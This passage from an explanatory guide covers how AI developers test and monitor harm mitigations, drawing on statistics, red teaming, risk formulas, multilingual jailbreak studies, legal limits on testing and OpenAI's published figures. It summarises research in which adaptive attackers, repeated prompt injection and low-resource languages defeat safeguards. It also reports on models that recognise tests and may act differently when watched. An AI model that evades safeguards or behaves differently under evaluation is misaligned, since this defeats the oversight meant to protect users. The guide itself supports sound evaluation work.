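The upper limit on the failure rate is higher than 3/*n* if the tests are not independent or the grader misses failures, and both faults are common. If the testers wrote 30 requests and rephrased each one ten times, 300 clean answers may provide little more evidence than 30, which would put the limit near 10 percent. If the grader catches only 80 percent of leaks, the limit after 300 clean results is 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25 percent.

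### Fixed tests and testers who adapt

This calculation accounts only for chance. It assumes that real users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers, and that assumption fails when someone tries to defeat the mitigation.

In a fixed test, every version of the product receives the same requests, so the developer can compare March's results with June's. In red teaming, testers respond to what the product does and try something else when an attempt fails. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says red teaming differs from fixed benchmarks in that it focuses on how safeguards hold up against an adversary and is used to find new risks.

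Testing a mitigation against a fixed set of attacks and testing it against attackers who adapt to it can give opposite results. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When attackers adapted to each defence, they succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them. The study pitted experts against research defences, so this figure does not predict how often a commercial product fails. But it shows that a near-perfect score on a fixed test is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand determined attackers.

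The attack success rate a developer reports also depends on how many times it tries each attack. In prompt injection, someone feeds a model input designed to get around its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that the success rate of these attacks has fallen slightly over time, but attackers who have ten tries still succeed about half the time. If every try had the same independent chance, that would be about 7 percent per try. A developer that tested each attack once could then truthfully report 7 percent, which would greatly understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

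A developer needs both a fixed test set and adaptive testers, and should not average their results. A fixed set that resembles ordinary use gives the failure rate for ordinary users and shows whether an update has made things worse. Adaptive testers show how much work it takes to break the mitigation.

The result of a test depends heavily on who the testers are and what they stand to gain. Clymer and colleagues want testers to have at least as much information, money and tools as real attackers, and to be free to attempt the requests in any order. Testers should earn a bonus for getting past the mitigation, and they should not own shares in the developer, because shareholders profit when the product is released. The developer also drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

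### From testers' effort to an estimate of risk

Adaptive testing produces a record of how many harmful requests each tester completed in how many hours. Clymer and colleagues turn this record into an estimate of harm per year. Their example is an unskilled person working alone who wants to cause harm on a large scale, and their basic formula is:

> risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage one success causes, *f*(*t*) describes how much time people are willing to spend, and *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*. Experts estimate most of these values. The developer calculates the risk with the protected assistant, subtracts the risk without any assistant, and treats the difference as the harm its product adds.

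The formula represents safeguards as extra time an attacker needs. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 40 requests and can use two a day, so the work takes 20 days with an unprotected model. If testing shows that getting around the safeguards adds 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. If one in five people willing to work for 20 days would also work for 50, the safeguards deter roughly four in five.

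The estimate changes after release because the testers keep working. They search the internet for new tricks and buy them on black markets if real attackers could afford to. When they find a faster way past the safeguards, the estimated delay shrinks and the estimated risk rises. The developer commits to repairing the safeguards or restricting access within a month, before the risk passes its limit. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month period arbitrary, but they test it by simulating the sudden appearance of a trick that defeats every safeguard. With their example values, the risk takes three months to cross the limit, because attackers still need a long time to finish their work.

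Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the model's assumptions are false, and argue that a developer can choose values that err on the side of caution. For harms to individuals, several of the assumptions fail badly:

- **Every serious attempt takes at least two weeks.** An image tool can undress someone in a photograph in seconds. Clymer and colleagues say that their case is difficult to justify where a few requests can do significant harm, and they leave fast-moving harms as an open problem.
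- **The number of attempts per year is fixed.** Grok's output of images rose about fourteenfold within days after Musk's post.
- **Attempts are independent.** People who make abusive images share their methods, so one success can lead to thousands.
- **Time is the only thing that matters.** Fear of exposure may deter someone who has plenty of time.

If abusers can easily get the same abusive pictures from a rival's tool, a developer that subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway could estimate that its own product adds almost none. But under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that helps to produce such a picture is involved in the harm even if somebody else would have helped instead. For harms of this kind, the developer should report the total without this subtraction.

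When there is no attacker, as with the parent who asks for a child's medicine dose, there is no delay for the model to measure. The developer can instead estimate the number of failures by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the failure rate. If parents ask 200,000 such questions a year in one language, and 600 tests produced no wrong dose, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5 percent, or 1,000 wrong doses a year. The safety case format is still useful because it requires the developer to list each claim with its evidence, including the claim that the 600 test questions resemble what parents ask.

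### Testing in every language

A mitigation that works in English can fail in other languages. For the 2023 paper *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into other languages. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1 percent of the requests in English, but to 79 percent in at least one of four languages with little text available for training. The highest rate for a single language was 53 percent.

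Those users were simulated attackers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, by Deng, Zhang and colleagues, also covers people who write in their own language with no intention of evading safeguards. For both ChatGPT and GPT-4, harmful content was about three times as likely in languages with little training text as in widely used ones. The models in both studies are long out of date, so the percentages should not be applied to current products. But the cause remains, because safeguards learn from examples and most languages have few of them.

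A developer therefore needs enough tests in each language. If it spreads 300 tests over 20 languages, each language gets 15, and even if all 15 pass, the failure rate in that language could still be as high as about 18 percent. The graders also need a separate check in each language, because a model that judges English answers well may misjudge answers in Hausa. Translating English requests is cheap, but the translations miss local slang, insults and ways of hinting, so some of the requests should come from people who speak the language every day.

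### Reporting results that others can compare

Even careful tests are of limited use to outsiders if every company reports them differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three of the most detailed model reports of spring 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, against a common reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each report contained useful details that the others lacked.

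That standard covers tests of what a model can do. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, and it makes seven recommendations, two of which are about comparing companies. Developers should report results on shared tests, broken down by type of risk and including the share of harmless requests that the safeguards block. They should also report in a standard form how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model does once they have.

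A third recommendation is to report on each major version of a product instead of once per model, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. Two more are for developers to specify how protection will increase as models become more capable, and how they reassess that protection when new findings emerge. The last two are to give vetted researchers wider access, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes its restrictions.

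Most of this applies easily to human rights. A report on the address chatbot could give the failure rate for each language and kind of request, with the number of tests and the upper limit. GovAI also notes that current evaluations mostly examine model-level safeguards and leave out other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release. If a company's report gives only model results, the rest of the system may be untested.

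### Models that recognise a test

Test results may not carry over to real use if the model can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 times in 100, compared with 92 for people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, found that it had become more common for models to make this distinction, which made reliable testing before release harder.

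A model that recognises a test may behave more carefully than usual, making the measured failure rate too low. It may also behave less carefully if it treats the people in an obviously invented scenario as fictional. The safety case depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in use. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models were unlikely to have a motive for helping attackers, and could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass testing. The second argument has become weaker as models have improved. The problem mainly affects mitigations that rely on the model's own conduct, such as refusal training, and is much less of a concern for filters that only sort text.

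Developers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from real conversations, with names and other personal details replaced, and by removing signs of a test, such as implausibly tidy scenarios. If the model writes out its reasoning, reviewers can search it for remarks about being tested and compare the failure rates in cases with and without such remarks. If the rates differ, the developer should not rely on the overall failure rate.

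### Tests that the law restricts

In many places, it is a crime to test whether a model can produce sexual images of children by trying to generate them. In the UK it is illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, even when AI generated them. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies therefore could not legally test whether a model could produce them, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. The same applied to extreme pornography and to intimate images made without consent, so developers could not verify that their safeguards against these kinds of material worked.

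The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April 2026, is meant to change this. According to the UK government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the Act allows the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess image generators built for child abuse material, for purposes such as testing what the generators can do. Under the wider testing defence described in the memorandum, ministers would make regulations, which Parliament has to approve, and then authorise individual testers. Ministers could attach conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorisation, and a tester who breaks the conditions could be fined. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, named AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

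The Act protects a tester only if regulations are in force and the company has its own authorisation. The law firm DWF reported in July, in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), that only certain provisions of the Act had taken effect. In August, the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still marked the new offence of making or supplying such generators as not in force.

In 2025, US federal law on child abuse images had no exception for safety testing. The ban on possessing such images has a defence for someone who has fewer than three and promptly destroys them or reports them to the authorities, without letting anyone else see them. This defence may help someone who finds an image by accident, but it does not cover production. A prosecutor could treat a tester who deliberately asks a model for such an image as attempting to produce one.

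Without an authorisation, a developer can take legal advice and then test whether its filter blocks written requests while image generation is switched off. It can also use a substitute, such as requests to undress consenting adults in photographs. Clymer and colleagues accept substitutes if the developer can justify them, for example by showing that it trained its safeguards as thoroughly on the substitute as on the real harm. Either way, the developer learns how often the filter misses a request, but not what the image model would produce in response to a missed request.

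## Measuring a mitigation in live use

After release, the developer can count how often the harm happens with real users rather than testers. Most of the work is finding the harmful conversations, because they are rare and unlabelled.

It also has to keep two quantities apart. Prevalence is the share of all live conversations that contain the harm, while the failure rate is the share of relevant cases in which the harm gets past the mitigation. Suppose 0.5 percent of conversations with the address chatbot include a request for a private person's address, and 4 percent of those requests succeed. The prevalence of leaks is 0.02 percent (0.005 × 0.04), or 200 in a million conversations. If prevalence halves the next month, the mitigation may have improved, or half as many people may have asked. The developer can only tell which if it also estimates how many people ask. (Figures without a named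 source are again fictional.)

### Estimating prevalence

The most direct method is to have people read a random sample of conversations. If 20 of 10,000 contain the harm, the estimated prevalence is 0.2 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.12 to 0.31 percent. If the next month's sample contains 10, the harm may have halved, but chance could also explain the drop. If a sample of *n* conversations contains none, the prevalence could still be as high as about 3/*n*, as with tests before release that find no harm.

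The sample has to come from everywhere the mitigation is supposed to work, including every app, language and time of day. The result also depends on the unit of measurement. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A company that reported users one year and messages the next could appear to have cut the problem by two thirds.

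Random reading is slow, because at a prevalence of 0.2 percent reviewers read about 500 conversations to find one that matters. A developer can instead read more of the risky traffic and correct for having done so. Suppose a classifier, which is a program that sorts content automatically, flags 12,000 of a million conversations. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 170 harmful ones. They also read 4,000 of the 988,000 unflagged conversations and find one. The developer scales each result up to the group it came from:

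> flagged: 12,000 × 170 ÷ 1,000 = 2,040
>
> unflagged: 988,000 × 1 ÷ 4,000 = 247
>
> prevalence: (2,040 + 247) ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ 0.23 percent

Dividing 171 by 5,000 without the scaling would give 3.4 percent, about fifteen times too high. With the scaling, these 5,000 conversations give roughly the same precision as 28,000 drawn at random.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the single harmful conversation in the unflagged group. One in 4,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.12 percent, which would mean nearly 1,200 missed conversations instead of 247. Reviewing this group is useful even though reviewers find almost nothing there, because it shows what the classifier misses. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation abuse* describes internal expert review that takes place only when a classifier flags possible abuse, which limits how much staff read but cannot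 show them what the classifier misses.

### Correcting for classifier error

A developer that wants a daily figure cannot wait for reviewers, so it uses the share of conversations that the classifier flags. This share can be badly misleading when the harm is rare.

The correction needs two properties of the classifier. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless conversations it leaves alone. If *p* is the true prevalence, the flagged conversations consist of harmful ones that the classifier caught and harmless ones that it flagged by mistake:

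> flagged share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives:

> true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the correction used earlier for graders, where the catch rate was the sensitivity and the wrong-flag rate was 1 minus the specificity. With 1.2 percent flagged, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, the true prevalence is 0.002 ÷ 0.89, or about 0.22 percent. In a million conversations, that means:

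| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2,022 | 225 | 2,247 |
| Harmless | 9,978 | 987,775 | 997,753 |
| Total | 12,000 | 988,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 2,022 of the 12,000 flags (about 17 percent) are correct, even though the classifier judges 99 percent of harmless conversations correctly. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It estimates that 0.01 percent of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a classifier with a specificity of 99.9 percent would wrongly flag about ten messages for every one that shows such signs.

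As with graders, a small error in the specificity can change the estimate a lot. If the specificity is 0.988 instead of 0.99, the top of the fraction becomes 0.012 + 0.988 − 1, and the estimated prevalence falls to zero. If it is 0.992, the estimate doubles to about 0.45 percent. To measure the specificity to within 0.1 percentage points, reviewers would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations. Reading a sample from the flagged and unflagged groups takes far less work and avoids the problem. Because 170 in 1,000 flags were correct, flagged conversations alone contribute about 0.2 percentage points to prevalence, whatever the specificity is.

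The classifier is more useful for tracking change between these readings. If the flagged share rises from 1.2 to 1.3 percent, the estimated prevalence rises by about 0.11 percentage points (0.001 ÷ 0.89), and this barely depends on whether the specificity is 0.99 or 0.988. This holds only if the specificity stays the same between readings. It could fall if, for example, a popular crime series led thousands of people to discuss its plot and some of their harmless conversations triggered the classifier.

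Developers also change the classifier. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes cases where content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity, and says the company was adjusting its thresholds. After such a change, the classifier flags more conversations even if users behave as before. The developer should run the old and new settings on the same sample of conversations to separate the effect of the new threshold from a real change in harm.

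### Finding out whether the mitigation caused a change

A fall in prevalence after a mitigation goes live may have other causes, such as changes that week in the model, the news or the mix of users.

A *before-and-after series* is the easiest comparison to make, but also the easiest to misread. If weekly prevalence was 0.21, 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 percent before the release, and 0.17 and 0.16 percent after it, the average fell by about 15 percent. But prevalence was already falling at the same rate before the release, so the mitigation may have done nothing. The developer needs enough earlier measurements to see the trend, and should look for a break from it at the release date. It should also avoid releasing anything else at the same time.

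*Comparison groups* help to rule out changes that affect everyone. Suppose a company launches a filter in Spain in March and in Portugal in June. By May, prevalence has fallen from 0.50 to 0.30 percent in Spain and from 0.48 to 0.40 percent in Portugal. Portugal's drop of 0.08 percentage points cannot be due to the filter, so the company subtracts it from Spain's drop of 0.20 points and attributes the remaining 0.12 points to the filter. This estimate is right only if prevalence would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries. The company can check earlier months to see whether it usually did.

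A *staged release* gives stronger evidence if the developer chooses at random who gets the mitigation first, because the groups then differ only by chance. The developer should randomize users rather than individual conversations, since someone whose request fails in one conversation may repeat it in the next. Even then, the groups can affect each other. For example, users without the mitigation may publicly post abusive pictures of users who have it.

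Measuring a mitigation's effect on a rare harm requires many users. In the earlier crisis example, the developer wanted the share of users in crisis who contact a helpline to rise from 4 to 6 percent. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise, it needs about 1,860 users in crisis in each group. If 0.15 percent of weekly users are in crisis, as OpenAI estimates, and they are different people each week, a chatbot with a million weekly users would have enough for both groups in about two and a half weeks. A chatbot with 50,000 weekly users would need almost a year. A small deployer may have to combine its data with that of others or accept weaker evidence.

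The developer can also *run a filter without letting it act*. The filter records what it would have blocked, and reviewers check a sample of those decisions. The developer can then estimate how many harmless requests the filter would block before any user is affected, but cannot learn how users would respond to being blocked. This method is safest when an older filter that still works stays active. If the new filter is the only protection, the developer may record a serious harm and let it happen.

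#### When withholding a protection is unethical

Every comparison with an unprotected group leaves some people at risk for longer. This can be justified if nobody knows whether the new version is better, the people who wait keep the protection they already have, and the developer will stop early if one group does clearly worse. It can also be justified if a company has too few reviewers to cover everyone at once, because choosing at random who comes first then withholds no protection that the company could have provided. If some users are at much greater risk, they should come first, and the company can compare people just above and just below the risk cut-off.

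When a developer already has good evidence that a protection prevents a grave or irreparable harm, it should not withhold that protection from some users to measure the effect more precisely. A filter that catches most sexual images of children should go live for everyone, because withholding it would harm the children in the pictures, who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The same goes for helpline information for someone who is suicidal.

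The developer can still compare two versions that both protect people. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) describes ChatGPT warnings that interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material and point people towards help. ChatGPT also removes the conversation and pauses their access for 24 hours. Researchers from the universities of Kent and Tasmania, who advised OpenAI on the approach, had independently evaluated a trial of deterrent messages. A developer could randomly assign people different wordings of such a warning and compare how many in each group try again, while blocking the material for everyone.

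### OpenAI's figures on sensitive conversations

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Later that month, the company published estimates of how common conversations with people in distress were and how much the model's replies had improved. It measured the improvement in live traffic, in a review by clinicians and in an automated test with more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area tested.

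| Area | Weekly users | Messages | Fall in undesired replies, live traffic | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians | Acceptable replies in the automated test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

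The prevalence figures in the first row cover only possible emergencies related to psychosis or mania. A reply is undesired if it does not fully meet OpenAI's own written standards, which outside mental health experts reviewed.

All three methods showed an improvement, so the replies likely did get better by these standards. The size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the live and automated results are relative to the GPT-5 version of 15 August, so the percentages in one row are not three estimates of the same thing. OpenAI also chose the automated test cases because models were likely to fail on them, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

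The live figures are the most relevant to users, but they show only a relative fall. A 65 percent fall could mean that undesired replies dropped from 20 to 7 percent of these conversations, or from 2 to 0.7 percent. Ten times as many people would still receive a bad reply in the first case as in the second. OpenAI compared live traffic before and after the update, without keeping a group of users on the old version. The company had also expanded access to crisis hotlines, moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and added reminders to take breaks. These changes may have helped, but the comparison cannot show how much each one contributed.

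Clinicians agreed with one another on 71 to 77 percent of verdicts. Random disagreement tends to make the difference between two models look smaller than it is, so the true improvement may be larger than the clinicians measured. A mistake that all the clinicians shared would not appear as disagreement.

The most important gap in these figures is that they cover what the model wrote but not what happened to the users. In Shift's chain, they are output indicators. OpenAI could add a behavioural indicator, such as how many users in crisis open the helpline link. OpenAI warns that later figures may not be comparable because it keeps refining its definitions and methods. To keep figures comparable, it could retain a sample of the 2025 conversations, with suitable privacy protection, and score them again under each new definition.

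### OpenAI's classifier for child abuse images

Companies find known child abuse images by comparing each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. New images have no fingerprint, so companies need a classifier to find them. In November 2026 OpenAI released a free one to vetted organisations. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI evaluated the classifier on images users had uploaded and estimated that it would flag 48 percent fewer images than the company's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. The images it flagged were about twice as likely to contain abuse as those flagged by the existing tool.

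The last two results express the same finding. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total number of flags falls to 52 percent of what it was, the share of correct flags rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.52, or about 1.9. The estimate does not include the original share, which could have risen from roughly 5 to 10 percent or from 40 to 80. Either way, reviewers look at about half as many images for the same number of finds, and staff see fewer innocent people's pictures.

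"About as many" is also a comparison with the old tool, so it will not reveal a kind of image that both classifiers miss. To find such misses, the developer needs images that someone has identified by other means. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that receives reports of such material, and published the results by estimated age, race and sex. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out a large gap between racial groups in these results. The main signal detected about 61.3 percent of abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5 to 90.3 percent for the other racial groups reported. The share it missed was therefore two and a half to four times as large for images tagged as Black as for the other groups.

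If live images resemble the test set, the classifier protects Black children less. It would also distort any count of victims, because the same amount of abuse would produce fewer flags for Black children. A company that uses the classifier to estimate prevalence needs to adjust each group's figure for the classifier's sensitivity to that group. Rodriguez and colleagues praise OpenAI for publishing the gap and note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better, because their developers don't publish these figures.

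ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) lists further limits that OpenAI disclosed. The classifier is weaker on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video. ROOST makes free safety tools and was OpenAI's partner at the launch, and one of Rodriguez's co-authors works there, so neither source is entirely independent.

ROOST also notes that the share of correct flags can differ greatly between a test set and live traffic. On a test set with 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items, the conversation classifier, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.99, would make 900 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so 99 percent of its flags would be right. In live traffic, where 0.22 percent of items are harmful, only 17 percent of its flags would be right. A company that planned its review team from the test result would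 hire far too few reviewers.

Newsroom America summarises results reported by three early users of OpenAI's classifier. At fal, a company that hosts image and video models, reviewers confirmed 72 percent of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material. The video company invideo AI said one in four flagged cases led to a ban. SafetyKit, a content moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90 percent of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. These results measure different things. The 72 percent is the share of flags that were correct at a strict threshold, the 90 percent is the share of one kind of image that the classifier detected, and the share of flagged cases that led to a ban depends partly on invideo AI's own rules.

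Counts of hotline reports cannot replace these measurements. According to ROOST, such counts reflect how much companies detect and report, so they may rise when tools improve even if the amount of abuse stays the same.

### What is missing in monitoring

Companies have no common standard for producing figures like OpenAI's. In March 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which catalogues what practitioners lack. The researchers held three workshops in 2025 with companies, academics and government staff, and reviewed 87 papers.

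Participants often did not know what to measure, how to measure it or what to do when they found a problem. They asked for trusted guidelines and for independent assessments of the many monitoring tools on sale. Several gaps affect the methods described above directly:

- **Baselines and thresholds.** Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines at all, and wanted agreed limits beyond which a change calls for a review. (How to set such limits is a matter for the decision to revise a mitigation.)
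- **Correct answers to check against.** Labels for live data often arrive late, cost a lot or never appear. Without them, a company cannot work out a classifier's sensitivity or specificity.
- **Drift.** It is hard to notice that live data has moved away from the test data, and harder still if the company keeps adjusting the system in response to what it sees.
- **Uncertainty.** One participant called measuring and recording it "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored".

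Other gaps arise because developers and deployers each hold only part of the information. A developer may not know how a deployer uses its model unless the deployer monitors that use and shares the results. A deployer cannot see inside the model and may not know that its staff use a chatbot through personal accounts. Contracts and privacy law can prevent both from sharing logs. When a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, it may be unable to monitor the copies and cannot take them back.

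Companies also have reasons not to monitor mitigations, since monitoring costs money, experts are scarce, and a company that publishes its failures may attract lawsuits while its rivals stay silent. Participants reported that many organisations do not monitor whether people break the terms of service, for instance by retraining a model to produce child abuse images. It also remained unclear how to tell whether some groups suffer more than others.

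Rao and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure how common each gap is. Their literature review ended in June 2025, before OpenAI published either set of figures. Still, Bengio and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in November 2025. They say evidence on how well safeguards work in practice is lacking partly because the pace of development leaves little time to test under realistic conditions or collect data systematically.

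A company can close some of these gaps without waiting for a standard. It can record a baseline before each release, have people label a small sample every month, and publish the uncertainty interval with each estimate. It has much less control over what its customers and suppliers tell it, unless it writes reporting duties into their contracts.

### The privacy cost of reading conversations

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. When a company reads these conversations to check whether a mitigation works, it interferes with the privacy of everyone in the sample, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong. Users who know that strangers may read their messages may also stop asking for help. The company should read no more than it needs, and should be more willing to read conversations when the harm is serious than when it is minor.

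Reviewers can read less if they concentrate on conversations that a classifier flags as risky, but the people flagged then lose more privacy than others. If the classifier wrongly flags one dialect more often, speakers of that dialect bear most of that loss. The developer should check who is flagged as well as how many flags are right.

Removing names may not be enough to protect privacy, because a conversation about a rare disease in a small town could still identify the patient. Rao and colleagues cite a similar warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's actions in incident reports could help an outsider identify its user. Reviewers should therefore work inside a closed system where they cannot copy text, and see only the part of the conversation they need. The company should log their access and delete the sample after a fixed period.

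Another option is to have a model read the conversations and show staff only summaries of large groups of them. Anthropic's tool Clio does this to report overall patterns of use. Its developers, quoted by Rao and colleagues, describe a trade-off between privacy and detail, and acknowledge that the tool cannot establish for certain what a user intended. A summary of 10,000 conversations about medicines might leave out the six in which a child received the wrong dose. Clio-style summaries are therefore better for discovering new kinds of problems than for estimating how often rare ones occur.

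If a company needs only a count, it can store a deliberately unreliable record of each conversation. Suppose the system reverses the classifier's verdict at random in one case out of ten before saving it, and keeps no text. If the classifier flags 1.2 percent of conversations, about 11 percent of the saved records will show a flag, and only about one in ten of those will be genuine. A leaked record then proves very little about anyone. The company can still recover the total, because it chose the error rate itself:

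> flagged share = (saved share − 0.1) ÷ 0.8

The correction is the same as the one for classifier errors, with sensitivity and specificity both exactly 0.9. The added noise means the company needs many more conversations for the same precision, which matters little for a service that handles millions a day. The method protects only the saved records, since the classifier still has to process the original text. It also leaves no text for reviewers to read, so the company needs a separate sample to check the classifier.

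Asking users for permission to read their conversations respects their choice, but the people with the most to hide are probably the least likely to agree. Results from volunteers may therefore understate the harms that people find most embarrassing. The company can compare the share of flagged conversations among volunteers with the share among all users to see how far the two groups differ.

Privacy can also conflict with checking for discrimination. OpenAI could find its image classifier's lower detection rate for Black children only because the test images were labelled with estimates of race, age and sex. Such labels are sensitive, but a company can limit the intrusion by labelling only a small test sample, keeping the labels away from user accounts and publishing no figure for a group so small that readers could recognise its members.

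## Evidence from affected people and outside testers

The measurements described so far all use something the company holds, such as a model, a test set or a log of conversations. Some harms never appear in these sources, however large the sample.

People who never use the product leave no conversation for reviewers to read. A woman whose face appears in a fabricated nude may have no account with the image tool. People whose personal data a developer scraped for training may not have an account with the developer either. *Amnesty International denounces ‘AI’ breaches of human rights* reports that Amnesty International wants companies to stop this scraping.

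Other harms happen after the conversation ends, so the log doesn't record them. A caseworker may paste a chatbot's fluent but faulty summary into a file, and three weeks later a family loses its benefits.

Reviewers can also read a harmful conversation and miss the harm because they have no label for it. Suppose an Indian landlord asks a chatbot about prospective tenants, and it guesses their caste from their surnames. If the company's list of harms covers race and religion but not caste, a reviewer may mark the conversation as harmless. Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that such lists reflect human choices about what to name, measure and address, and that companies often design theirs for operational needs such as setting priorities. A classifier trained on an incomplete list has the same gaps, and so does any prevalence estimate that relies on it.

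### Complaints as evidence

A grievance mechanism exists to give people a remedy. It also brings in evidence from people the company would not otherwise hear from, provided that staff record more than a category and a closing date. For each complaint, they should write down:

- what happened, in the person's own words, before anyone sorts it into a category
- whether the person used the product
- the date, country, language, product and, where possible, model version
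- how grave the harm is, whether it is continuing and whether anything can undo it
- which mitigation should have prevented it, and what that mitigation did
- what the company did in response, how long it took and whether the person considers the matter settled

Linking a complaint to a mitigation takes some investigation. Suppose a woman complains that a stranger was waiting for her because the address chatbot, the fictional example from earlier, had told him where to find her. She has no account, so an investigator sends a similar request to the version that was running that day and checks the filter's records. The filter may have missed the answer, or the stranger's app may have had no filter. The filter may also have worked as designed, if the chatbot gave her workplace and shift times and the developer had promised to protect only home addresses. In that case the requirement is too narrow,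 and repeating the original test would not reveal the problem.

If 11 of 20 complaints in a quarter concern workplaces, the developer has good reason to rewrite the requirement, even if the measured failure rate is still on target. It should not conclude that 55 percent of all leaks concern workplaces, since some leaks are more likely than others to lead to a complaint. The developer should add each confirmed case to the test set, with the personal details replaced, and give reviewers a new label for it.

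Complaints can also help test whether monitoring detects harm. If a classifier that flags conversations without blocking them flagged only 2 of 20 cases confirmed through complaints, it is probably missing most harm of this kind.

### Why few complaints may mean a hidden channel

The number of complaints depends on how many people suffer harm and on how many of them report it:

> estimated cases = complaints ÷ reporting rate

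Twenty complaints imply 2,000 cases if people report 1 percent of cases, but only 200 if they report 10 percent. If complaints then fall from 20 to 10, the harm may have halved, or a redesign may have moved the report button to a menu that few people open.

Reporting rates vary with the harm. If a model ranks a job applicant low because of her name, she may never learn that a model was involved, so the reporting rate for that harm could be close to zero. Shame and fear of retaliation stop other people from reporting, and some cannot read the language of the reporting form.

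To estimate what share of victims complain to it, the company needs a second source of cases. Suppose a helpline for victims of image abuse asks 150 people harmed with the company's tool whether they complained to the company, and 3 say yes. The estimated reporting rate is then 2 percent, so if the company received 20 complaints, there were about 1,000 cases. Because only three people in the sample complained, the 95 percent confidence interval for the rate is wide, from about 0.4 to 5.7 percent, which corresponds to roughly 350 to 4,800 cases. The true number may be higher still, because people who call a helpline are probably more likely to complain than other victims.

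A less expensive check is to compare complaint rates between countries. If 300,000 Canadian users send 12 complaints and 3 million Nigerian users send none, chance cannot explain the difference, since the Canadian rate would produce 120 complaints from Nigeria. Either the product does far less harm in Nigeria, or Nigerians cannot find the complaint channel or do not trust it. The company can test the channel by asking a local organisation to file complaints from an ordinary phone, without an account, and see whether anyone replies.

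A company that makes its channel easier to find should expect more complaints, and should not count that rise as a failure.

### The tests in Principle 31

Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles lists eight criteria for an effective grievance mechanism outside the courts. The last one applies only to mechanisms that companies run, alone or with others.

| Criterion | What it requires | A question to ask about an AI product |
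|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | The people it serves trust it, and someone answers for its fairness | Can the product team close complaints about its own work? |
| Accessible | Those people know about it and get help with barriers such as language or fear of reprisal | Can a person without an account complain in Hausa? |
| Predictable | The procedure is clear, with a time frame for each stage | Does the form state when a human will reply? |
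| Equitable | Complainants have the information and advice they need | Can they see the output that harmed them? |
| Transparent | Complainants hear about progress, and the public can see how the mechanism performs | Does the company publish outcomes as well as totals? |
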